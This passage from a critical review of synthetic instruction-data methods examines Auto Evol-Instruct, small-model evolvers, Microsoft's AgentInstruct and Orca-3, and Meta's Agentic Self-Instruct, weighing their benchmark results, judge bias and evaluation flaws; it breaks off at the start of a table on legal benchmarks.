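Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models*, had models write the rules as well. Their method, Auto Evol-Instruct, begins with a general prompt that doesn't name any operations. The evolving model lists ways to make an instruction harder, plans which to use, rewrites the instruction with 10 to 20 added words, and checks the result for anything unreasonable.

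A second model, the optimizer, improves this prompt over about 10 steps. In each step, the evolving model takes 10 instructions and rewrites them over one or more rounds. The optimizer reads the sequence of rewrites, lists what went wrong and revises the prompt to prevent it. It does this five times independently to produce five candidate prompts. The evolving model tries each candidate on 50 other instructions, and the candidate with the lowest failure rate goes on to the next step. The researchers then run the final prompt on the whole dataset.

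The failure rate is the number of failed rewrites divided by 50, and a script detects failures from the responses. If a response begins with "Thank you" and ends with a question mark, the rewrite probably wasn't a request. If it contains "please provide", the rewrite probably left out information the task needs. In one example, an instruction to classify a dog, a cat and an ant became an elaborate instruction to classify "the provided objects", without listing them. Zeng and colleagues want the prompt whose data produces the best student, but training a student for every candidate prompt would take far more compute than counting failures. The failure rate measures how often rewriting breaks an instruction, but it gives little indication of whether the other instructions got harder.

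One of the paper's own examples starts from a GSM8K training question about the total number of clips Natalia sells if she sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The first prompt produced a padded version about "individuals categorized as friends". The optimizer flagged the wordiness and instructed the evolving model to change the problem's variables, operations and conditions instead. The next version was cleaner, but the answer was still 48 + 24 = 72, so the question was no harder than the original.

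The method did well overall. The table shows results for the smaller students: Mistral 7B for the first three benchmarks and a 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama for HumanEval. GPT-4 judges both MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, and AlpacaEval, which reports a win rate.

| Training data | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 6.88 | 84.1 | 56.9 | 57.9 |
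| Evol-Instruct | 6.80 | 86.7 | 63.2 | 61.6 |
| Auto Evol-Instruct | 7.51 | 84.4 | 70.7 | 65.9 |

The step-by-step revision accounts for only part of this. With GPT-3.5 as the evolving model, GSM8K scores were 61.4 for Evol-Instruct, 62.7 for the general starting prompt and 64.4 after revision. The revision added 1.7 points, or about 22 of the 1,319 test questions, which could be chance. It helped more when the researchers started from a deliberately crude prompt, raising the score from 59.4 to 62.7. Scores fell quickly after 12 steps of revision. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the prompt had accumulated unnecessary material, but the versions they print for steps 12 and 15 differ by one sentence, so the cause is unclear.

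*Evolutionary Task Discovery* (2026) criticises the Evol-Instruct family for relying on loosely worded rewriting rules, which give little control over how a task combines skills or how complex it becomes. It proposes two separate operations instead, one to combine skills and one to raise complexity.

### Smaller models as evolvers

Zeng and colleagues also found that a stronger evolving model produced better data. When they replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, the GSM8K score rose from 64.4 to 70.7. But the evolving model also wrote the responses, so the gain may have come from better answers rather than better questions.

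Hui, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers*, separated evolving instructions from answering them. They had a small and a large model from the same family evolve the same seeds, and then had a third model, Qwen-2.5 72B, answer all the instructions. They tested Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2 (7 and 72 billion), and trained six different students on each dataset. The average scores over the six students, calculated here from the paper's results, were higher with the small model's instructions on every benchmark. The benchmarks included IFEval, which tests whether a response obeys requirements that a script can check, such as a word limit, and MATH, which contains competition problems.

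| Evolver | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.2 | 55.2 | 8.5 | 40.0 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 57.0 | 9.8 | 43.0 | 34.4 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 34.8 | 56.7 | 8.7 | 42.7 | 30.2 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 37.2 | 58.6 | 9.2 | 43.1 | 32.5 |

The differences are small and don't hold for every student. With Llama 3.1 8B as the student, the large evolvers gave better HumanEval scores in both families. Most of the MBPP difference comes from one student, Mistral 7B, which scored 6.0 with data from the large Llama and 19.6 with data from the small one. Without Mistral, the two Llama evolvers are level on MBPP. The IFEval results are more consistent, with the small evolver ahead in 11 of 12 pairings. At the very least, the large models had no overall advantage as evolvers, and they cost much more to run.

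Hui and colleagues think that large models are overconfident. They looked at the probability that the evolver gave to its most likely next token at each position in the text. These probabilities were lower for Llama 3.1 8B than for the 70B model, so the small model chooses from a wider range of continuations, and they argue that this makes its instructions more varied and more complex. They attribute the difference to the large model's greater skill at following instructions. That fits the evolving prompt, which asks for only a slight increase in difficulty. A model that follows the prompt less closely will increase the difficulty by more than it asks.

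The difficulty ratings fit this account. The small Llama's instructions were harder after two rounds than the large one's were after three. Its third round made the instructions too hard. Nearly 70% of its rewrites of Alpaca's instructions were rated "very hard", and the student's scores on IFEval and code dropped, although its mathematics scores held up. The weakest students, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, did slightly worse on IFEval when trained on the small evolver's data, probably because the instructions were too hard for them.

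To deal with such instructions, Hui and colleagues score each pair by how hard it is for a model to predict. With Q for the instruction, A for the response and L for the average loss per token, the score is

L(A | Q) / (L(Q) × L(A))

The existing measure L(A | Q) / L(A) is low when the instruction makes the response easy to predict, which suggests that the model has little left to learn from the pair. Very hard instructions can score high without being useful, so the researchers also divide by L(Q), which lowers the score of instructions that are themselves hard for the model to predict. They applied this to the small Llama's third-round rewrites of Alpaca. A student trained on the top-scoring quarter reached 34.0 on IFEval, compared with 33.1 for the full set and 30.9 for the quarter selected with the older measure.

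## AgentInstruct and Orca-3: teams of agents working from raw documents

AgentInstruct, which a Microsoft team published in July 2024, starts from raw documents rather than the dataset of instructions that Evol-Instruct needs. GPT-4 writes both the requests and the responses. The team trained Mistral 7B mostly on these pairs and called the resulting model Orca-3.

### From better answers to new questions

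For the first two Orca models, Microsoft researchers used existing requests and tried to get better answers to them. *Orca 2* (Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues, 2023) explains that terse answers show little of how the teacher reached them, so a student trained on them may learn to write answers that have the right style but are wrong. For Orca 1, the researchers therefore took requests from a large collection of research datasets, added general instructions such as "think step-by-step", and had ChatGPT and GPT-4 answer at length. They trained the student, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, on the explanations along with the final answers.

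General instructions don't suit every task. In one example from *Orca 2*, GPT-4 had to put five shuffled sentences of a story in order. It failed with no special prompt and failed again when asked for step-by-step reasoning or an explanation. It succeeded only when the prompt gave a five-step procedure for this kind of puzzle. The team sorted 1,448 tasks into 126 groups and used the same prompt for all tasks in a group. During training they replaced these prompts with one generic message, much as Sun and colleagues had removed their principles, so that the student would learn to pick a strategy without being given the procedure.

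Both projects took their requests from existing research datasets. *Orca-Math* (Mitra, Khanpour and colleagues, 2024) added new ones, expanding 36,217 mathematics problems from existing datasets into about 200,000, with solutions from GPT-4 Turbo. Two agents produced some of the new problems. The suggester listed ways to make a problem harder, and the editor wrote the harder version. Mistral 7B scored 81.5% on GSM8K after tuning on this data alone. AgentInstruct keeps the suggester and editor but applies them to far more than mathematics.

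### Three flows

Mitra and colleagues define an agent loosely, as a language model with a role and instructions in its system message (standing text that comes before the conversation). Some agents also have tools, such as a search engine, a calculator or a code interpreter. A team of agents can therefore be a single model, GPT-4, run with many prompts.

Each document goes through three fixed sequences of agents, called flows:

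1. **Content transformation** rewrites the document into a form that makes it easier to write tasks about.
2. **Seed instruction generation** produces tasks from a taxonomy, a list of task types that the researchers drew up for the skill in question.
3. **Refinement** makes those tasks harder or better, using suggesters and editors.

The team built flows for 17 skills, including reading comprehension, coding, creative writing, brain teasers and multiple-choice questions. The taxonomies have more than 100 subcategories in total.

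In this design, variety comes from the taxonomy and the documents. The taxonomy makes GPT-4 write types of task that it might rarely produce otherwise, much as Sun and colleagues' 20 question types did for LLaMA. The documents supply the subject matter, so an agent given a text on kidney disease has to write about that topic.

### One article, from web page to exam question

Mitra and colleagues' example of the reading-comprehension flow starts with a health article about uric acid, which covers where the substance comes from, what high and low levels can cause, and how doctors test for it. An article like this can support factual questions, but not questions about what would strengthen or weaken an argument, because it doesn't make one.

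The first flow has nine agents, and a script picks one at random. Most turn the article into another kind of text, such as a debate, a meeting transcript, a poem or a satire, and one copies it. In this case the script picked the agent that writes arguments. That agent argued in a paragraph that high uric acid may increase the risk of cardiovascular disease, but conceded at the end that nobody has conclusively shown that one causes the other.

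The rewrite changed the content as well as the form. The original wrongly calls purine, the source of uric acid, a type of protein, and the new passage omits this error. It also cites "recent studies" on heart disease. The researchers print only the start of the original article, which mentions no such studies, so the reference may come from later in the article or from GPT-4. The flow has no step that compares the new passage with the original. An invented fact would do limited harm here, because the passage is part of the prompt, which the standard loss excludes.

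The second flow has 43 question types, including one where the reader picks the new fact that would most strengthen an argument. The agent for this type wrote a question with five options. The intended answer is probably D, that a significant number of patients with cardiovascular disease have high uric acid. D isn't very strong support, because it gives no figure for people without the disease. Option E, that people with a family history of the disease are more likely to have high uric acid, is arguably about as good.

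In the third flow, the suggester proposed an option that seems to strengthen the argument but has no direct bearing on whether uric acid causes the disease. The editor rewrote two options:

- Option C had been about dietary supplements that lower uric acid. It became a placebo-controlled trial in which medication to lower uric acid did not reduce cardiovascular disease.
- Option E became a study that links high uric acid to other risk factors, such as diabetes, without establishing a direct causal link.

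The new question is harder because the wrong options now sound like medical evidence, and a reader has to work out whether each one supports or weakens the claim. It is also better because E no longer competes with D as the answer. However, the editor gave away part of the trap by stating in E that the study doesn't establish causation.

Other agents in this flow change the passage so that the question has no answer or the opposite answer. Training on those examples can teach a student model to notice when a text doesn't answer a question. Evol-Instruct had nothing similar, and its filter discarded short apologies as failures.

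Refinement looks more like Evol-Instruct when the skill is editing text. One agent used an announcement of a finance conference to write a task: put the event details in a more casual tone. A suggester and an editor then produced three harder versions. One required a funny story told to a friend, another a poem in rhyming couplets, and the third a social media post with slang and emojis in at most 280 characters.

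### Inventing a set of tools

For tool use, the seed is a piece of code or the description of an API, a function that one program offers to others. In the example from Mitra and colleagues, the seed describes a single function that lists food items with their nutritional values. An agent imagines what else the same library might contain and adds nine more functions, among them ones to create a meal plan, track a user's meals and delete a food item. (In other cases, an agent searches for similar code instead.)

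The second flow then writes tasks for this library, each needing one or more functions. The user sometimes leaves out necessary details, and in a few tasks the right function doesn't exist. The third flow increases the number of steps. In the finished example, a user wants a vegetarian meal plan of about 1,500 calories a day and, in the same message, asks to track meals, get recommendations, see a weekly summary, add a recipe, correct one dish's calorie count and delete another dish. The assistant lists seven actions and calls the meal-plan function. After receiving the plan, the assistant summarises it and asks for details it needs for the next steps.

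The agent had made up the meal-plan function, so there was no real service to call and the function's reply must be made up too. That may not matter much for teaching a student how to call functions. A bigger concern is that the assistant breaks the rules in its system message. At each step it is allowed only to call a function or stop, and it has to stop with a failure notice if the user has left out a required value. In its second message, it instead asks the user for the missing values. That is arguably more helpful, but it teaches the student to ignore a format it has been given.

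One example is little evidence about a dataset of millions, though the researchers chose to print this one. They write that AgentInstruct can include verification and filtering flows, but they don't describe any or report how many pairs these removed. Wang and colleagues and the *WizardLM* team used crude filters for Self-Instruct and Evol-Instruct, but they at least described the rules.

### What went into the 25.8 million pairs

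The flows produced about 22 million pairs from seeds in two public text collections (KnowledgePile and AutoMathText), some free textbooks from the publisher OpenStax, and openly licensed code. Mitra and colleagues added about 3.8 million older pairs from Orca 1, Orca 2, Orca-Math and other public datasets. These older pairs make up about 15% of the training set's 25.8 million, but in their abstract Mitra and colleagues describe 25 million pairs as AgentInstruct's output. The same figure appears in Microsoft Research's *Orca-AgentInstruct* (2024), the blog post that announced the release of about 1 million of the pairs.

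The team used no benchmark data as seeds for the new pairs, and they present this as an advantage because the student should learn general skills rather than particular tests. But some of the older pairs, which make up that 15%, came from benchmark training questions. *Orca-Math* started from existing problem sets that included GSM8K's training questions, and *Orca 2* used training questions from GSM8K, DROP (a reading test) and ARC. Using these is legitimate because they are not the test questions, but they give a student practice with the same kind of question, which affects how to read the results.

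Training took a lot of compute for a model of this size. The team ran three passes over the data on 152 Nvidia A100 chips for about 200 hours, or roughly 30,000 chip-hours, compared with 24 for Alpaca. They don't report what the GPT-4 calls cost.

### Orca-3 against two baselines

Mitra and colleagues compare Orca-3 mainly with Mistral 7B Instruct, the version that Mistral's own developers tuned to follow instructions. They also trained Orca-2.5 on the 3.8 million older pairs alone. The table shows nine of their benchmarks. AGIEval uses questions from exams such as the SAT and the LSAT (the American law school admission test). BBH consists of 23 hard reasoning tasks. DROP asks questions about a passage that require counting, sorting or arithmetic. ARC here includes both the easy and the hard questions.

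| Benchmark | Mistral 7B Instruct | Orca-2.5 | Orca-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval | 40.5 | 42.7 | 56.8 | 62.0 |
| MMLU | 58.6 | 60.3 | 70.0 | 67.1 |
| BBH | 44.7 | 48.6 | 61.8 | 76.1 |
| ARC | 82.7 | 86.4 | 92.5 | 93.4 |
| DROP | 58.1 | 65.2 | 71.1 | 67.4 |
| GSM8K | 54.1 | 74.3 | 83.1 | 86.9 |
| GPQA | 29.5 | 27.7 | 28.1 | 33.9 |
| IFEval | 48.6 | 45.3 | 49.5 | 79.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 17.1 | 13.5 | 24.8 | 55.0 |

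The team's headline figures are relative improvements over Mistral 7B Instruct, such as 40% on AGIEval (16 points) and 45% on AlpacaEval (8 points). The gains are still large, and most are on tests with fixed answers.

AgentInstruct's data produced a better model than Mistral's own tuning did, but the two training recipes differ in the source, amount and style of their data, so the comparison with Mistral 7B Instruct can't show that the agents were responsible. The baseline may also not have been hard to beat. *Mistral 7B* (2023) describes the first Instruct model as a "simple and preliminary demonstration" built on public datasets. However, the baseline here is a later version (0.3), whose tuning may have been more thorough, and Orca-3 starts from version 0.1 of the base model.

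Orca-2.5 is the more useful baseline because it was trained on the older pairs without the 22 million new ones. On AGIEval, MMLU and BBH, Orca-2.5 was only 2 to 4 points ahead of Mistral 7B Instruct, and Orca-3 was another 10 to 14 points ahead. Orca-2.5 already had a larger share of Orca-3's lead over Mistral 7B Instruct on GSM8K (20 of 29 points), DROP (7 of 13) and ARC (nearly 4 of 10). Those are the three benchmarks whose training questions the *Orca 2* team had used, which probably explains much of the difference.

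The 54% improvement on GSM8K is weak evidence for AgentInstruct. *Orca-Math* had already raised Mistral 7B to 81.5% with 200,000 pairs. Orca-3 scored less than two points higher with about 130 times as much data, although it was also learning many other skills.

Comparing Orca-3 with Orca-2.5 doesn't isolate the effect of the agents either, because Orca-3 was trained on nearly seven times as many pairs. To find out whether the flows matter, the team would have needed to produce 22 million pairs from the same documents in a simpler way, for instance by asking GPT-4 to write a question about each passage and answer it. They could also have removed one flow at a time. Without such a test, the extra points could come from the agents, the documents, the amount of data or more exposure to GPT-4's writing.

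There is better evidence that individual flows taught the skills they were designed for. One flow covers retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers a question using documents found by a search. Mitra and colleagues tested this skill on medical questions, although the flow's seeds were not medical. On PubMedQA, the test set where the documents matter most, the three Mistral-based models all scored between 27% and 30% without them. With the documents, Orca-3 scored 58.2%, Mistral 7B Instruct (version 0.1 in this test) scored 30.2%, and Orca-2.5 fell to 19%. Since the models had similar scores without the documents and were given the same ones, Orca-3 had evidently learned to use them. On another of the five test sets, however, the documents lowered Orca-3's score from 55.4% to 51.9%.

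The LSAT results also point to specific teaching, though less flatteringly. On logical reasoning questions, Orca-3 scored 63.1%, compared with 46.3% for Mistral 7B Instruct and 43.5% for Orca-2.5. The team designed the reading flow with this test in mind: they mention the LSAT's assumption, strengthening and flaw questions as a reason for turning articles into arguments, and their taxonomy includes all three types. The seeds contained no LSAT questions, though GPT-4 may have memorised some. Building the exam's format into the flow is reasonable for a developer who wants a model that can analyse arguments, but it means the LSAT score doesn't measure how well the training carries over to unfamiliar kinds of question.

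### Where it did not help

Orca-3 scored about 4% lower than Mistral 7B Instruct on GPQA in relative terms, a difference of six out of 448 questions that could easily be chance. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and none of the smaller models did much better than that. *Orca 2* warns that tuning can teach a model how to solve a task but doesn't necessarily give it new knowledge. The GPQA result fits that warning, because better reasoning won't help a 7-billion-parameter model much if it lacks the graduate-level chemistry that a question requires.

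All the flows include instructions about format, but Orca-3 improved by only 2% on IFEval, or less than one point, and stayed 9 points below GPT-3.5. It improved by 12% on FoFo, which tests whether a model can follow complicated formats. GPT-4 grades FoFo, whereas a script checks IFEval's requirements. One possible explanation is that the training data contain many responses that only roughly meet their requirements. An editor agent can ask for a post of at most 280 characters, but if nothing counts the characters, the student will also learn from posts that are too long. GPT-4 missed about a fifth of IFEval's requirements, so as a teacher it would have made such mistakes fairly often.

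### The scores above GPT-4's

Orca-3 scored higher than its teacher, GPT-4, on MMLU (70.0 to 67.1) and DROP (71.1 to 67.4). The training data could in principle explain this, since agents with tools may write better data than GPT-4 would alone, but for MMLU the more likely explanation is that the team's figure for GPT-4 is too low.

| GPT-4 score | AgentInstruct team (2024) | Orca 2 team (2023) | OpenAI (2023) |
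|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.1 | 80.6 | 86.4 |
| DROP | 67.4 | 71.6 | 80.9 |

OpenAI's scores, from its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), are not directly comparable, because the prompts included worked examples (five for MMLU and three for DROP). *Orca 2* used no examples, though, and many of the same researchers worked on both Orca papers. Between those two papers, GPT-3.5's MMLU score fell only from 68.9 to 68.3, while GPT-4's fell by more than 13 points. As a result, GPT-3.5 also beats GPT-4 on MMLU in the 2024 results, which is hard to believe.

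The team may have used a different version of GPT-4, or a prompt that suited it badly. They let each model answer freely and then had GPT-4 work out which option the model had chosen, so an answer that discussed several options without clearly choosing one could be marked wrong. Orca-3 would be less likely to answer that way because it had trained on many multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, Orca-3 is at least 10 points below both of the other figures for GPT-4.

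On DROP, the gap between student and teacher does seem small. Orca-3 scored 71.1, and *Orca 2* reports 71.6 for GPT-4 under similar conditions. But Orca-3 was probably trained on DROP's training questions, while GPT-4 was given no worked examples showing what kind of answer the test expects.

### Orca-Bench, and GPT-4 as a judge of its own student

Mitra and colleagues also built a test of their own, Orca-Bench. They held back 100 examples for each of the 17 skills, plus a second set of harder questions for one of them. GPT-4 had written the reference response to each example, and each model's response got a rating from 0 to 10 against that reference. The final score is

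10 × (sum of the student's ratings) / (sum of GPT-4's ratings)

so GPT-4 gets 10 by definition. Orca-3 scored 9.55, Mistral 7B Instruct 8.31, ChatGPT 8.13 and Orca-2.5 only 7.13. After a single pass over the training data, Orca-3 was already at 9.35.

This result is much weaker evidence than the ones on public benchmarks, because the flows that produced the test also produced the training data. Orca-3 had seen millions of examples with the same task types, formats and phrasing, while the other models had seen none. The team expected a gap and wrote that if AgentInstruct worked, models like Mistral 7B Instruct should score well below 10 on its data. Orca-Bench is good evidence that the student learned what the flows were designed to teach, but it provides little evidence about how the student handles requests from other sources.

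The choice of judge adds a second problem, since a judge may prefer a student model trained on its own answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers. Each of the three large models then judged the students against one another.

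Their measure compares the win rates that two judges give the same student. If GPT-4o prefers its own student to Gemini's in 60% of comparisons, while Gemini prefers GPT-4o's student in only 40%, the average is 50% and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The researchers calculate the same percentage for Gemini's student and take the mean of the two. Across two benchmarks, the result was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so the bias is common but not universal. It was strongest on subjective questions and for the smallest students.

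Li and colleagues did not test Orca-3, but it fits the case they describe, since GPT-4 both taught and judged a fairly small student. The bias can't explain the whole result, because Orca-2.5 had also trained partly on GPT-4's answers and still came last on Orca-Bench. The same bias could also affect AlpacaEval, MT-Bench, FoFo and the team's summarisation tests, in which GPT-4 found invented content in 21% of Orca-3's summaries and 31% of Mistral 7B Instruct's. GPT-4 also helped to mark the multiple-choice and mathematics tests, but there it only had to identify an answer and compare it with a key, which leaves less room for bias.

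### The public pairs against other datasets

Microsoft's release of about 1 million pairs let other researchers compare the data with other datasets of similar size. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) tuned two base models on the AgentInstruct pairs and on two newer public collections, the Tulu 3 mix (0.94 million examples) and SmolTalk (1.04 million). They kept the training settings the same and averaged the scores over 14 benchmarks.

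| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | SmolLM2 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.7 | 31.1 |
| AgentInstruct pairs | 47.7 | 32.4 |
| Tulu 3 mix | 50.3 | 35.2 |
| SmolTalk | 51.4 | 35.5 |

The AgentInstruct pairs improved both models, but by less than the other two collections did. The small model gained only 1.3 points. Part of the reason may be that the other two were designed for these models, Tulu 3 for Llama 3.1 8B and SmolTalk for SmolLM2. Both collections also combine material from many sources. Tulu 3, for example, includes requests from real users and prompts that GPT-4o wrote to fill the gaps.

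Even so, the comparison weakens the case for the agents, because mixtures from simpler methods produced better student models from about the same number of examples. If AgentInstruct's pairs are individually no better than others, much of Orca-3's improvement probably came from having 22 million of them. Automatically producing that many usable pairs is still an achievement, even if it doesn't make each pair better.

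### The limits that the team reports

AgentInstruct's flows run without people once they exist, but to build the flow for each skill, someone has to decide how to transform documents, list the types of task and write the agents' instructions. Mitra and colleagues describe this manual work as a limitation and suggest automating it. They also warn that running many agents with tools can take a lot of resources.

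Because the pipeline starts from documents, poor documents can lead to poor data, and the student model may pick up any bias in them, possibly in a stronger form. The team also notes that Orca-3 keeps many of the limitations of Mistral 7B and will probably do worst in areas with little training data.

AgentInstruct acknowledges that it can't say exactly how good its data are. Synthetic examples may miss some of the complexity of real ones, and it is difficult to confirm that they represent the intended situations. People can read only a tiny fraction of the 22 million pairs, so any check of the full set has to be automatic. A script can count characters or test whether a function call has the right form, but the simplest automatic way to test whether a question is any good is to have models try to answer it.

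## Agentic Self-Instruct: keeping only tasks that separate a weak solver from a strong one

Prompting a model to write a hard question does not measure how hard the question will be for the student. Evol-Instruct's prompts ask for slightly harder instructions and AgentInstruct's suggesters propose complications, but neither method tests the results on the student before training. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes control over difficulty as a recurring challenge for this kind of data. Agentic Self-Instruct, which a team at Meta published in 2026, has a small model and a large one attempt each question and keeps the question only if the large one does clearly better.

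### The baseline: planning before writing

The Meta team compares its method with chain-of-thought Self-Instruct (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier method from the same company. In the original Self-Instruct, GPT-3 continued a list of tasks. *CoT-Self-Instruct* instead shows a model two seed questions and has it write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it writes a new question of similar difficulty, which it also solves.

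Questions with a single checkable answer also go through a filter. The model answers the finished question several times from scratch, and a script drops the question if the most common answer differs from the one the model gave when writing the question. The table shows the average score of a 4-billion-parameter student model over three mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark.

| Training questions | Number | Average score |
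|---|---|---|
| None | | 36.1 |
| Self-Instruct | 5,000 | 42.7 |
| Self-Instruct, with reasoning for the answers only | 5,000 | 49.5 |
| Chain-of-thought Self-Instruct | 5,000 | 53.0 |
| The same, after the filter | 2,926 | 57.2 |

About two-thirds of the improvement from 42.7 to 53.0 came from reasoning about the answers, and the rest came from also planning the questions. The filter added another 4 points while removing 41% of the data. It removes questions with wrong answers and questions that are too hard for the model, but it keeps ones that are too easy, because a model answers an easy question the same way every time. It also can't be used on open-ended questions, which have no single answer to compare.

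### How the loop works

In *Autodata*, Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) describe a general framework in which an agent writes data, tests it and revises its approach, as a human data scientist would. Agentic Self-Instruct is the version they tested. A model called the orchestrator directs four others: a challenger that writes questions, a weak solver, a strong solver and a judge. The weak solver is the model the team wants to train.

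In the main experiments, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6 model serves as the orchestrator, challenger and judge. The solvers are two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, with 4 billion and 397 billion parameters. The team notes that one model could serve as both solvers if the strong version had more computing time or extra information. That would matter to a developer with no stronger model, but the reported experiments all use the two Qwen models.

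The seeds for the computer-science questions are research papers. One round goes like this:

1. The challenger reads a paper and writes some context, a question, a reference answer and a rubric, which is a list of 10 to 15 weighted criteria for grading answers.
2. A quality verifier (Kimi again) checks that the context doesn't give away the answer, that the question requires reasoning and that the rubric is well formed.
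3. The weak solver answers three times. It sees the context and the question but not the paper. The judge grades each answer against the rubric, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. If the weak solver's average is low enough, the strong solver also answers three times.
5. The orchestrator accepts the question if the strong solver averages at least 0.65, the weak solver averages below 0.5, and the gap between them is at least 0.20.

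The maximum score for the weak solver leaves it room to improve. The minimum score for the strong solver is a check that the question can be answered and that the rubric is reasonable. If a question fails, the orchestrator sends the challenger every failed question so far, with its scores and the reason it failed, and asks for an entirely new question from a different angle.

The orchestrator's prompt, printed in an appendix, has looser limits than these. The weak solver can average up to 0.65, and the strong one needs only 0.60. The weak solver averages 0.458 on the accepted questions, which would be surprisingly high if it scored below 0.5 on every one, so the data may have been produced with the looser limits.

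### One paper, three questions

Suppose the seed is a paper about a company that trains its spam filter afresh every night, using only the messages that users reported that day. In this invented example, the challenger needs three rounds:

1. It asks why nightly training helps a spam filter. The weak solver averages 0.74 with general remarks about spam changing over time. The orchestrator records the question as too easy, and the strong solver never sees it.
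2. It asks how far the filter's accuracy fell in the fourth week. The quality verifier rejects this because it tests recall of a number, so neither solver runs.
3. It describes the set-up and asks what kind of spam the filter will start to let through. The weak solver suggests new kinds of spam and averages 0.42. The strong solver works out that it will be familiar spam, because nobody reports messages that the filter has already blocked, and averages 0.81. The gap is 0.39, so the orchestrator accepts the question.

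The first-round score is realistic, since weak models get about 74% on questions about why something works, according to the challenger's prompt. Real papers often take more rounds. Meta's *Autodata*, a web article published in April 2026 before the full paper, shows a question that passed in the sixth round, when the weak solver scored 48% and the strong one 93%.

### Results on computer-science questions

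Kulikov and colleagues ran the loop and the baseline on the same collection of papers and had Kimi grade both solvers on the questions.

| | Chain-of-thought Self-Instruct | Agentic Self-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Weak solver | 0.677 | 0.458 |
| Strong solver | 0.696 | 0.772 |
| Gap | 0.019 | 0.314 |
| Rounds per accepted question | 1 | 6.59 |

On the baseline's questions, a model with about 100 times as many parameters scored only 2 points higher, even though the prompt had asked for challenging questions. Of 880 sampled rounds that came before an acceptance, 80% failed because the question was too easy and 13% because the strong solver couldn't reliably answer it either.

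A large gap is partly guaranteed, since the loop throws away every question without one. Each solver gets only three attempts, so some questions could have passed because the weak solver happened to do badly. That doesn't seem to have happened much, since the untrained weak solver scored only 0.366 on 100 accepted questions that the team held out for testing.

From more than 10,000 papers, the loop accepted only about 2,800 questions, and a final pass by the quality verifier cut these to 1,300. The same verifier had already approved all 2,800 during the loop, so its approval was not very reliable. A round that fails at the weak solver takes at least eight model calls (one to write, one to verify, three to answer and three to grade), compared with three for a whole rewrite in Evol-Instruct.

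The gap also may not measure reasoning alone. The solvers don't see the paper, and the later rounds tended to move toward specific algorithmic steps and numerical claims in it. A model with 397 billion parameters may do better on such questions because it knows more, or even remembers the paper. The team acknowledges that some questions and rubrics were too closely tied to particular experimental numbers to test general reasoning.

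To test whether the questions were useful for training, the team trained the weak solver on them with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In GRPO, the model answers the same question several times, and each answer gets a reward, which here was Kimi's rubric score. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

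The student therefore learns from its own answers instead of copying the generator's responses, as it would in ordinary instruction tuning. A mistake by the generator can still do harm if it gets into the rubric, because the student will then earn rewards for repeating it.

The team trained one copy of the weak solver on 1,300 questions from the loop and another on 1,300 baseline questions that had passed the same quality verifier. They then tested both copies on 100 held-out questions from each source.

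| Model | Baseline questions | Loop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B, untrained | 0.630 | 0.366 |
| Trained on baseline questions | 0.727 | 0.500 |
| Trained on loop questions | 0.774 | 0.632 |

The model trained on the loop's questions did better even on the baseline's questions, so it had learned more than the style of its own training set. But both test sets come from the pipelines under comparison, and Kimi wrote the questions, supplied the rewards and graded the tests. Li and colleagues found that a judge model can give higher scores to students that imitate its writing. Here the connection is more direct, because the student was trained to raise Kimi's scores. Both trained copies had this advantage, so it doesn't easily explain why one beat the other, but it could exaggerate how much either improved on the untrained model. The team reports no outside benchmark for the computer-science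 questions.

### Legal questions were too hard

The second experiment used court opinions and other public legal documents. An extractor agent picks out the facts and legal principles in a document. The challenger then invents a new client whose problem those principles cover, and writes the question as that client might. For example, a ruling that an anonymous tip alone doesn't justify a police stop could lead to a question from a driver who was stopped after an anonymous tip.

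This time the baseline's questions had the opposite problem. The weak solver averaged 0.159 and the strong solver 0.717, so most of the questions would have passed the computer-science rule. Many were still of little use for GRPO. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the formula for an answer's advantage, the number that determines how strongly training favours it:

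advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four answers score 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the advantages are −1, −1, 1 and 1. If all four score 0, no answer scores above the average, and the question provides no training signal. On many of the baseline's legal questions, four or five of the weak solver's five attempts scored 0.

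Kulikov and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed thresholds with a judge that evaluates tasks case by case. The judge uses the rubric and the scores from five attempts by the weak solver and three by the strong one to assess whether the weak solver's answers vary enough for GRPO to work. If they don't, it sends the challenger a specific suggestion, such as writing a task that requires applying a principle step by step instead of recalling it.

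After an average of five rounds, the weak solver's score had risen to 0.283 while the strong solver's had barely changed at 0.698, so the gap narrowed from 0.558 to 0.415. The weak solver's scores on the same question also varied more, with the standard deviation rising from 7.9 to 12.6 points. In computer science the loop had widened the gap, so a large gap evidently doesn't make a question useful in itself. The student needs questions that it answers better on some attempts than on others.

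The legal experiment also has the best outside test, *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), for which qualified lawyers wrote 500 legal tasks and a rubric for each. The half on which models scored lowest forms a hard subset. Kulikov and colleagues trained the weak solver on 2,800 questions from each source and had both GPT-5 and Kimi grade the answers.

| Model | All, GPT-5 grading | Hard, GPT-5 grading | All, Kimi grading |
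|---|---|---|---|
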